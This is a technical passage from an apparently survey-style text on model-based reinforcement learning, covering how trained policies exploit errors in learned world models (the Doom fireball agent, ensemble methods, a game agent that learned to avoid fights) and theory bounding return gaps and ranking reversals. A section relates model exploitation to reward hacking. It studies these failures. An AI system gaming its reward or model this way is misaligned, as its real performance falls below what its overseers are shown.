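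The variances of real returns and errors add up to $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so imagined returns have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's imagined return is therefore about

$$10 + 2.51 \times 2.24 \approx 15.6 .$$

Real differences between the policies account for only one fifth of the variance in imagined returns (1 out of 5). On average, then, only one fifth of the winner's apparent lead of 5.6 points is genuine, and its real return is about

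$$10 + \tfrac{1}{5} \times 5.6 \approx 11.1 .$$

The return gap is 4.5 points, although the model's error averages zero across the 100 policies. Selecting the policy with the highest simulated return is enough to create this gap. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

A real return of 11.1 falls short of both the 15.6 scored in the model and the 12.5 that the truly best of the 100 would earn, but it is still better than the 10 that a random pick earns on average. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 18.6 in the model and 11.7 in reality, so the gap grows to 6.9 points even as the real return rises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the more an agent plans inside a model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. When errors are independent, more searching does widen the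 gap, but the agent still gains a little from it. Such errors waste effort and produce false expectations, but they don't explain how a trained policy could become worse than an untrained one.

### When the chosen policy is worse than a random pick

Selection does serious harm only if the world model overrates bad policies so much more than good ones that it ranks the bad ones higher.

Suppose the error rises by 1.6 points, on average, for each point that a policy's real return falls, while the overall standard deviation of the errors stays at 2. A policy worth 9 now scores about 10.6 in the model, and a policy worth 11 scores about 9.4. The policy that scores highest in the model, out of 100 candidates, has an imagined return of 13.4 and a real return of 8.9, so the program would have done better to choose at random. Adding candidates now makes the outcome worse, as the last two rows of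 this table show.

| Candidates | Model's errors | Imagined return of the winner | Its real return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Independent of quality | 13.4 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | Independent of quality | 15.6 | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | Independent of quality | 18.6 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | Rise by 1 per point of real return lost | 14.3 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | Rise by 1.6 per point of real return lost | 13.4 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
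| 10,000 | Rise by 1.6 per point of real return lost | 15.2 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

With 100 candidates, the return gap is 4.5 points both when selection helps and when it harms, so a large gap alone does not show that training has made a policy worse. Showing that requires comparing the policy's real return before and after training. Whether selection helps or harms depends on how fast the model's error rises as real return falls. If the error rises by one point for each point of real return lost, the model predicts the same return for good and bad policies. If it rises faster, the model ranks worse policies above better ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition of exploitation on such reversals.

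Errors of this kind probably come from distribution shift. Most tasks have far more ways to fail than to succeed, so a policy that moves away from familiar behaviour will usually do badly. But a world model that has learned mostly from successes will still tend to predict success. In Singh's audit, the walking robot's recording contained no falls, so the model had no data that would make it predict one, even for a gait that would topple the real robot.

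*GroundedDream* (2026) compares weaker and stronger versions of one robot policy in learned world models and in a physics simulator, starting from the same conditions. Two of the world models overestimated success rates, most of all for the weaker versions. These errors were harmful because they narrowed the differences between the versions, but they apparently weren't large enough to reverse the overall ranking.

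A world model can also underestimate the reward for an unfamiliar behaviour. Training then moves the policy away from that behaviour, so the error never shows up as a gap between simulated and real returns. Because training favours behaviours the model overrates, the errors that show up in a trained policy's returns are a biased sample of the model's errors, even when the model is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic.

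### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of exploitation is Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, whose scores in the learned game and the real one differed by a factor of ten. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and compressed each video frame to 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy was a linear formula with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary search tried variants in the learned game and favoured those that survived longest, up to a limit of 2,100 steps.

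In early runs, the search found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs in some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. The actual game doesn't allow this. The network had learned only roughly how monsters and fireballs behave, so certain movements led it to predict things that break the game's rules. The policy also received the network's internal memory as input, which made such movements easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

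They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next frame from those the network predicts as possible. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. For each temperature, they trained an agent in the learned game and tested it in 100 rounds of the real game. Scores are average survival in steps, with standard deviations, and a score of 750 counts as solving the task.

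| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the actual game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

The top row, at a temperature of 0.1, has the largest gap, but its simulator is closer to broken than exploited. The monsters in the learned game fail to shoot whatever the agent does, because "a fireball appears" is never the most likely next event. Almost any policy then survives to the limit, so the search can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, and the result unsurprisingly does no better than random play. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they depended on how the agent moved.

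At a temperature of 1.0, the agent scores 277 steps more in the learned game than in the actual one, but it survives about four times as long in the actual game as random play does. Here the errors inflated the score without spoiling the policy, much as independent errors do in the selection example. At 1.15, the agent gets its highest score in the actual game, although its world model could not reliably track the number of monsters.

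### One network or several

Kurutach and colleagues studied the problem on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, including Hopper, Ant and a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah. They first used the usual training cycle with a single neural network as the world model. These policies often had high predicted returns but low returns in MuJoCo.

Stopping the policy's training earlier was not enough to fix the problem. The program can decide when to stop by testing the policy from starting states it hasn't trained on, but it runs those tests inside the same network the policy trained in. That network tends to repeat its mistakes, so an exploit that works from one starting state may also work from others.

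They then trained 5, 10 or 20 networks on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order in which each network saw the data. At each imagined step the program picked one network at random, as MBPO did a year later. Performance improved with more networks, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant, whose motion is harder to model. When networks are picked at random, an error that only one of them makes helps the policy at only a few steps, so a strategy that depends on it stops working. The improvement is therefore good evidence that policies had been exploiting the errors of individual networks. Adding networks does not address errors that all of them share because the same situations are missing from their data.

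Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that more networks can also make exploitation worse. Their method is deliberately optimistic so that the agent will explore actions that might turn out well. At each imagined step, as in the selection example, the program uses the highest reward predicted by any network and the predicted next state with the highest estimated value. The networks it chose most often were those whose predictions lay furthest from the group's average, and these tended to be the least accurate.

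They tested this on InvertedPendulum, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, with ten training runs for each setting. With three networks, the agent needed about 1,900 real steps to solve the task. With ten networks and no limit on how far a chosen prediction could stray from the average, it needed 5,850. Picking the maximum should cause some increase. If the networks' errors were independent and normal, the highest of three would lie 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of ten 1.54.

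Pacchiano and colleagues also plotted the policy's return inside the model and on the actual task over the first 3,000 real steps. In some settings, including the one with ten networks and no limit, the return was high inside the model and close to zero on the actual task. (The caption and the text disagree on which colour marks which curve, but the text explicitly describes the return as higher inside the model.) The agent in that setting eventually solved the task, presumably because it kept collecting real data and the networks learned from its failures.

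### A collapse that no imagined score revealed

The Doom, MuJoCo and pendulum results date from 2018 to 2020. Partly in response to such failures, later agents use short rollouts, several networks or a constant supply of new data. Kieto's game is the most informative recent case because its training deliberately avoids short rollouts. Each imagined episode runs for 1,400 ticks, compared with 15 to 20 steps in the Dreamer family of agents. All policy updates use imagined games, while real games against the built-in network are used to test the policy and collect data for the world model.

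An early problem was the reward for experience points, which heroes collect by killing weak units. The world model gave too much of this reward, so the policy learned to collect experience instead of winning. When Kieto halved the reward and added others for steps towards victory, the share of real games won rose from 5.7% to 33.7%.

Further training then failed in two runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of six. In each run, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The program reset the policy to its best earlier version nine times in total, but the policy kept collapsing. The world model was already learning from the policy's latest games in both runs, so fresh data alone did not prevent the collapses.

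In the real games, kills, deaths and wins all fell, and matches lasted until the time limit. The policy was learning to stop fighting because this earned a high reward in the model, where dying was penalized and heroes who stayed out of trouble gained too much experience. In the actual game, a team that avoids fights doesn't win. Removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, which supports this explanation but suggests that it is incomplete. Only a constraint that kept the policy close to an earlier version stopped the collapse.

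Kieto correlated several measurements with the number of real wins during the slower run's collapse. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both rise and fall together, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience points | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
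| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

The real kills and deaths were a much better warning than anything measured inside the model. In one respect this is worse than the Doom case, where an agent that survives to the time limit in nearly every round looks suspicious. Here, the imagined scores gave no reason to stop.

To test how much the world model mattered, Kieto trained policies in two frozen versions of it, the original and the one retrained on the policy's games. Each run started from a policy that won 53% of its real games and lasted 40 updates, with two runs per version. Policies trained in the original model ended up winning 49% of real games, and those trained in the retrained model won 58%. The difference is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 14.7. Since only the world model differed, this is solid evidence that errors caused by distribution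 shift made the policy win fewer real games. It is less certain that the original model made the policy worse than it was at the start, because 53% is at the edge of the margin of error.

With fresh data, no death penalty and the constraint on the policy, the agent finally won 70.2% of 600 real games. The result is narrow because the agent faced only one opponent and won only when it played the side called radiant. The built-in network also never won as the other side when it played against itself.

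The gaps in the final policy's play also resemble gaps in the world model. Even after retraining, the model generated only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly paralyse an opponent) as the real game, and heroes in it died less than half as often as they should have. In real games, a stun preceded 7% of the enemy deaths, compared with 26% for the built-in network, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. The shortage of stuns gave the policy no error to exploit, but it also left the policy without the examples it needed to learn to use them. The missing deaths were an error in its favour, and it took on fights that it could survive only in imagination. Kieto presents this link as an inference, since nobody has yet repaired the model's stuns to see whether the policy starts using them. The policy also played in much the same style before the retraining, which is evidence against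 the simplest version of this explanation.

### Why the gap is small in some agents

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation of model errors and found little. Their agent has a Dreamer-style world model and policy, and also plans before every action. The policy proposes five action sequences, and the world model rolls each one out for 15 steps. The agent adjusts each sequence slightly to raise its predicted return, executes only the first action of the best one, and plans again from the next camera image.

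The test task was Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright using only a motor at the joint between the links. The motion is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly, which should make it hard for a world model to predict. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They plot the differences and describe them as quite small. The agent's average return was only 147 out of a possible 1,000 in the main comparison, so the model had plenty of room to overestimate returns, which makes the small differences meaningful.

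A horizon of 15 steps may limit the damage from model errors by giving them little time to grow. In the pencil example, a one-millimetre error grows to at most 32 millimetres in 15 steps, but to more than a metre in 50. Replanning from a real observation at every step may also help.

But replanning can't be the whole explanation, since this agent's policy and value function also learn from imagined rollouts, which pass prediction errors on to both, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. Two other features probably help. The agent collects new data with the same planner it uses in the test, so the world model learns from situations the agent actually gets into. It also searches very little, with 75 model predictions per action, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner. A light search is less likely to find an error to exploit. In the selection example with independent errors,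 the return gap is about 2.1 points for the best of five candidates, less than half the gap for the best of 100.

One task is weak evidence for a general claim, and Spieler and Behnke note that models of other environments may be less accurate. They found larger problems in the value function on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog with many joints has to run. Using a different agent, BMPC, they compared the size of its value errors with the return of each episode. Errors tended to be larger in episodes with lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with a planner that samples many action sequences, and −0.59 with Dream-MPC's planner. Errors concentrated in bad episodes make selection dangerous, but these correlations measure only the size of the errors and do not show whether the bad episodes were overrated. The weaker correlations with planning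 are consistent with replanning correcting some mistakes.

In a further test on Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke took a value function from an agent that had trained without planning and never learned to run well, and applied it to episodes from a much better policy. It predicted almost the same value for every episode, far below the actual returns, evidently because its training had included no running that good. An agent with this value function would have no reason to try the better behaviour, just as the maze agents that relied on their old model never found the new shortcut. Comparing the agent's imagined and real returns would not reveal the mistake, because the comparison only covers what the agent does.

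## What theory says about model error and exploitation

The simulation lemma uses a world model's single-step errors to bound the gap between imagined and real returns. Much of the later theory builds on it. Newer work is about whether a slightly wrong model can reverse the ranking of two policies, which matters more for training than the size of the gap.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The lemma uses two measures of error, and both describe the worst state and action rather than the average one. The first, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest error in a predicted reward. The second, $\delta$, is the total variation distance between the predicted and actual next states. If $\delta = 0.01$, the model and the environment never differ by more than one percentage point on the probability of anything that could happen next. For every policy, the return gap then satisfies

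$$\left|J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal M)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A reward error adds up over the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which explains the first term. A wrong transition can reduce the return more, because it can put the policy in a state where it earns nothing from then on. That loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it can happen at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the second term grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

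For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. Its world model learned from a recording without falls and predicts none, so $\delta = 0.01$. With an effective horizon of 10 steps ($\gamma = 0.9$), the imagined return is 10 and the real return is 9.17. With a horizon of 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$), the imagined return is 100 and the real return is only 50.3. Making the horizon 10 times longer therefore makes the gap between imagined and real return about 60 times larger, from 0.83 to 49.7.

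For the longer horizon, the lemma's limit is 99, about twice the actual gap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found out why it overshoots. The usual proof adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step. After 200 steps at $\delta = 0.01$ it has misplaced 200% of the probability, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and imagined distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps at least 13% remains. This gives the bound

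$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which nobody can improve, because an example like the falling robot reaches it exactly. (In Lobel and Parr's version, the model predicts the falls and the environment has none.) The table compares the two bounds when the predicted rewards are correct.

| Effective horizon, also the highest possible return | Usual bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 | Usual bound, δ = 0.001 | Tight bound, δ = 0.001 |
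|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 333 (Dreamer 3) | 1,106 | 256 | 111 | 83 |

In the bottom row, the usual bound at $\delta = 0.01$ is more than three times the highest return any policy could earn, so it contains no information.

The lemma also limits how bad a policy can be after training in the model. The best policy's return in the model may be too low by up to the bound, and the return of the policy that scores highest in the model may be too high by the same amount. As Lobel and Parr note, the chosen policy's real return therefore falls short of the best by at most twice the bound. At $\delta = 0.01$, the maximum shortfall is 1.7 points out of 10 for the short horizon and 99.5 out of 100 for the middle one, so the guarantee for the middle horizon rules out almost nothing.

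Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original lemma in a different form, with a separate error for each transition probability and returns over a fixed number of steps. They needed it for an agent that counts its visits to each state and uses its model only for states it has visited often enough. The model treats all other states as a single dead end with no reward. The agent uses this model to compute one policy for earning a high return among the familiar states and another for leaving them quickly. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of the two is always worth following. However, the number of visits they require grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which makes the method impractical for a robot with a camera.

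### Which errors change the return

The lemma assumes the worst error everywhere, but a policy visits only some states. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, write the simulation lemma as an exact identity. With the sign arranged to give imagined minus real return, it is

$$J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal M) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\!\left[\hat r - r + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\,\hat V^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\hat V^\pi\right)\right].$$

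Here $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state and action in the real environment, with earlier visits counting more. $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and predicted distributions of the next state, and $\hat V^\pi$ is the return that the model predicts from that state onwards. So an error affects the gap only if the policy visits the state and action where it occurs, and only if it changes the reward or the predicted return from the next state. Distribution shift matters because $d^\pi$ changes with the policy, so errors that had no weight before can come to dominate the gap.

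The size of a model's prediction error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions, while the largest possible error ($\delta = 1$) can leave the return of every policy exactly right. A small error does damage when the two actions are almost tied, and a large one is harmless when it concerns something irrelevant to the return. For example, a model that always predicts the wrong pattern of light on the kitchen wall is wrong at every step, but it can still predict correctly where the cup lands.

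For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, proposes training the simulator against an opponent instead of treating simulator learning as a prediction task. The opponent searches for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most.

The identity also shows that watching an agent fail cannot reveal whether it planned badly with a good model or planned well with a bad one. Zhu and colleagues construct two-step environments in which the model is correct about every action the agent takes and may be wrong only about an action it never takes. No number of recordings of the agent's real behaviour can distinguish these environments, so somebody has to try the other action to identify the cause of the failure. If the agent loses 10 points of return, no method that relies on such recordings can guarantee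 an average error below 5 points in estimating how much of the loss is due to the planner, and always guessing 5 does equally well.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

A model that underrates every policy by 20 points has a large return gap, but training in it would still favour the right policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by order rather than size. A world model and an environment form an exploitable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

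$$J(\pi,\mathcal M) > J(\pi',\mathcal M) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',\hat{\mathcal M}) > J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}).$$

The real environment and the model share the same reward function and differ only in their transitions. If a careful gait really earns 60 and a fast gait 50, but the model predicts 70 and 100, the pair is exploitable because switching to the fast gait raises the predicted return while lowering the real one.

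By the main theorem, any pair of models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Two models are equivalent if all policies rank in the same order in both, and a model is trivial if every policy earns the same return in it. The theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to it.

The theorem is not true by definition, because two different orders could differ only in their ties. The model might rate two policies as equal when one is better in the environment. An agent trained in such a model would sometimes miss an improvement but would never prefer the worse policy. The theorem rules out this harmless case, because the model and the environment always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

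Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't rule out reversals, by the same proof. If the two orders differ at all, every open subset of policies contains a reversal, however small the subset. This includes the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The values of such a function in any small region determine it everywhere, so if the two orders matched throughout one small region, they would match everywhere.

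### The gradient picture

The gradient of the return is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. Each policy has two gradients, one for the real return and one for the imagined return. If the two point in the same direction at every policy, both returns rank policies in the same order. Wherever the directions differ, even slightly, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

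Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one small unit adds 1 to both the real and imagined returns. Raising the second by one unit adds 1 to the real return and 2 to the imagined return. The gradients of the real and imagined returns are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are only 18 degrees apart. Lowering the first parameter by 3 units and raising the second by 2 changes the real return by −3 + 2 = −1 and the imagined return by −3 + 4 = +1. The policies before and after this change form an exploiting pair, because the imagined return rises while the real return falls.

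But training would not make this change. An update along the imagined gradient moves the first number by 1 and the second by 2, which raises the real return by 3. For small steps, the real return falls only when the imagined and real gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. The theorem proves that a bad direction exists, but an ordinary training run may never follow it.

The danger is greater late in training. At a policy where the real return peaks, the real gradient is zero, but the imagined gradient usually isn't. Training then continues past that policy, and the real return starts to fall while the imagined return keeps rising. The angle between the two gradients is therefore more informative about the risk at a given moment than the existence theorem is, but measuring it requires real rollouts.

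The theorem doesn't cover most agents in use. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set containing an open subset, within which the action probabilities in each state can change separately. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom policy had 1,088 parameters and far more possible inputs, so its policy set doesn't contain an open subset. The local argument about gradients still works with two or more parameters, so reversals are very likely there too, but the theorem no longer guarantees one in every small region.

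### Model exploitation and reward hacking

The definition is modeled on the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. In reward hacking, the environment stays fixed, and the intended reward function and a substitute rank two policies in opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. In model exploitation, the world model reverses the ranking of two policies. The proof defines a new reward for each state and action, equal to how often the second policy visits it in the real environment minus how often the first does. The second policy scores higher under this reward, while the first scores higher under the intended one. The construction is a little artificial, since it tailors the reward to one pair of policies, and no designer would write such a reward by accident. But it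 shows that the same two policies can be misranked through an error in either the model or the reward.

The reverse does not hold, because errors in predicting what happens after an action cannot reproduce every case of reward hacking. Suppose an agent should press the left button, but a faulty reward function leads it to press the right one instead, which is reward hacking. The return depends only on which button the agent presses, so no error in predicting what happens afterwards can change how the two buttons rank.

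The two problems also differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is always a substitute reward that changes the ranking of the policies without reversing any pair. No such guarantee holds for world models. In the counterexample, one policy earns the maximum reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. The guarantee fails there only because every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly.

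*Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) proves that, for a finite list of policies, a model ranks two policies in the right order if their real returns differ by more than twice the model's largest error on any policy. In reinforcement learning, though, each update compares the policy with close neighbours whose returns are nearly the same, so the difference may be too small to meet this condition.

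### How far ahead an agent can safely look

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a relaxed version. A reversal counts only if the environment prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies have to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them has to exceed $\varepsilon$. If the tight simulation bound is no larger than $\varepsilon$, no such reversal is possible. Solving for the horizon gives

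$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds, for rewards between 0 and 1.

For a tolerated reversal of $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps when the model error is $\delta = 0.01$ and $(2+\sqrt{4000})/2 \approx 32.6$ steps when it is $\delta = 0.001$. Making the model ten times more accurate therefore only about triples the safe horizon. A rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 and 31.6 steps.

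The square root comes partly from holding the tolerance fixed. A reversal of 1 is an eleventh of the highest possible return over 11 steps, but only about 1% of it over 101 steps. If the tolerance is instead always one eleventh of the highest possible return, the safe horizon is $1 + 0.1/\delta$, and ten times more accuracy extends it almost tenfold.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerated reversal of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerated reversal of 1/11 of the highest return |
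|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

With an effective horizon of 333 steps, Dreamer 3 would need an error below about 1 in 110,000 under the fixed tolerance and about 1 in 3,300 under the proportional one.

No better formula is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state, one of its two actions risks moving it to a state with no reward, and the model swaps the effects of the two actions. Most model errors do less harm than this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares four wrong models of a three-state environment at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the highest possible return is 10. The policies differ only in the probability of choosing the first action.

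| Wrong model | Error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effect | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| True model with 30% random movement mixed in | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| First random model with a reversal | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Second random model with a reversal | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The least accurate model in the table has a much smaller reversal than the model in the row below it, so $\delta$ alone doesn't predict the size of the reversal. The last two models came from a search of random models for reversals, so their rows don't show how common reversals are.

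A more basic problem for robots is that the formula suits small environments with discrete states, not continuous motion. If the environment is deterministic and the model predicts that a cup will land a millimetre from where it does, the predicted and true outcomes don't overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, the same as if the model were wrong by a metre, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the safe horizon shrinks to two steps.

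### Rankings in trained world models

Measured rankings are often much better than these bounds suggest. *PrimeSim* (2026) tests a video world model on eight robot policies whose success rates in a physics simulator range from 29% to 85%. The world model ranked all eight correctly. Its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7 at most, so it could not have misordered any two policies more than 14 points apart. A second video model, which started from a public video generator, underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points and ranked several policies in the wrong order.

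World models can reverse the ranking of well-known policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares three robot policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. When the world models used only two sampling steps per prediction to save computation, the three that had learned only to reconstruct images ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on the real robot. The other two kept the real order. The test is small, with only three policies, but it shows that a change in how a world model generates frames can be enough to reverse a ranking.

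Ariq and Ahmad ran a larger test on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each body they collected 45 policies from three learning algorithms, at different stages of training, and let a group of five networks predict their returns over 500 steps. About 2% of the 990 pairs came out in the wrong order for the cheetah and about 10% for the walker. (These shares follow from the reported rank correlations of 0.962 and 0.800.)

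The rankings held up because many of the errors cancelled. By the identity above, the error in comparing two policies is the difference between their separate errors, so any error they share cancels. The best walker policy earned 171 in the simulator, while the highest return the model predicted for any policy was 137. Yet for walker policies from the same training run, the error in the comparison was only about a tenth as large as their separate errors could have made it. The model reversed the order of only 4% of these pairs, compared with 19% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. For the cheetah, the errors cancelled much less, and no more within a run than between runs.

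Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per body for 500 further updates inside the frozen model. The average real return fell by 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. These losses are large, since the original policies' returns ranged from 40 to 116 for the cheetah and from 24 to 171 for the walker. The model ranked policies differently from the simulator in 30% of cases for the cheetah and 20% for the walker.

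This looks like exploitation, but on average the predicted return didn't rise either. Policies that exploit a model should at least do well in it, so some of the damage probably came from updates that failed to raise even the predicted return. The experiment shows that a model can rank finished policies well and yet be bad for training them further. It used only two bodies and ten policies for each, and it can't show how often the reversals proved by the theorem ruin a policy.

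### Separating wrong dynamics from wrong rewards

The results on exploitation assume that the rewards are right and only the transitions are wrong. In practice an agent often learns both from data, and reward labels may need a human judge. Timor and colleagues give each error its own term. They also measure the dynamics error as a distance, so a cup that lands a millimetre off counts as a millimetre. For deterministic environments, their bound is

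$$\left|\text{return gap}\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + D\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad D = \frac{m\,\gamma L_r}{1 - m\,\gamma L_f}, \qquad m = 1 + L_\pi .$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in the reward and in the next state. $D$ is the weight of a dynamics error relative to a reward error, and it depends on $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$. $L_f$ is the largest factor by which the dynamics can magnify a small difference in state or action, and $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the corresponding factors for the reward and the policy. Reward errors only add up from step to step, but a dynamics error puts the agent in the wrong state, where the policy chooses a different action that moves the agent further from the correct path.

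With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$ and the other two constants at 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. An error of 0.01 in each adds 0.1 and 1.8 to the bound, respectively.

The bound holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, which excludes many hard cases. For a pencil balanced on its tip, with $L_f = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the product is above 1 for any policy. A larger $L_\pi$ also always raises the bound, so a more responsive policy gets a weaker guarantee. In reality, a policy that catches the pencil whenever it tips makes errors shrink, but this kind of worst-case constant can't represent that effect.

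Timor and colleagues use the bound to divide a data budget. Transitions cost $c_{\text{dyn}}$ each and reward labels cost $c_{\text{rew}}$ each, and the errors fall as power laws, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \propto N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} \propto N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$. The bound is smallest when

$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = D\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}/c_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}/c_{\text{rew}}}.$$

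Spending on each kind of data should be proportional to how much its error still contributes to the bound, multiplied by how fast more data reduces that error. If dynamics errors account for most of the remaining bound but barely shrink with more data, an even split of spending can be right.

To estimate the exponents, the researchers built an artificial environment with 12 state variables from random neural networks, then trained new networks to predict it. The fitted exponents were 0.11 for dynamics and 0.96 for rewards, so ten times as much data cut the dynamics error by about 22% and the reward error by about 89%. If these exponents held as the budget grew, the best plan would be to collect about 3.7 times as many reward labels for every tenfold increase in transitions.

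The exponents are specific to that environment, where the reward is easier to learn than the next state because it is one number rather than twelve. In a second set of tests, on linear systems with a quadratic reward, both exponents were close to 1.

Timor and colleagues also compared the bound with actual return gaps in 525 test configurations. The gap never exceeded the bound, but in the median configuration the bound was about 65 times larger than the gap. The factor was about 29 on the linear systems and 286 on the artificial ones. Dividing the bound by 65 would not give a safe estimate, because in a few configurations the gap was more than 99.9% of the bound.

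This looseness carries over to the budget rule. On the linear systems, its recommended ratio of transitions to reward labels was typically about 2,000 times too high. When the researchers replaced the worst-case constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each error, the ratio was typically off by about 5% in the nonlinear test cases. But measuring that sensitivity requires evaluating the policy again in slightly altered models, which may be impractical for a large system. The rule is more dependable for deciding which way to adjust the ratio than for setting its exact value. Cheaper labels or a shorter horizon should raise the number of labels per transition. More labels reduce only errors that average out, not a systematic bias in the rewards.

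## Methods that limit exploitation of the model

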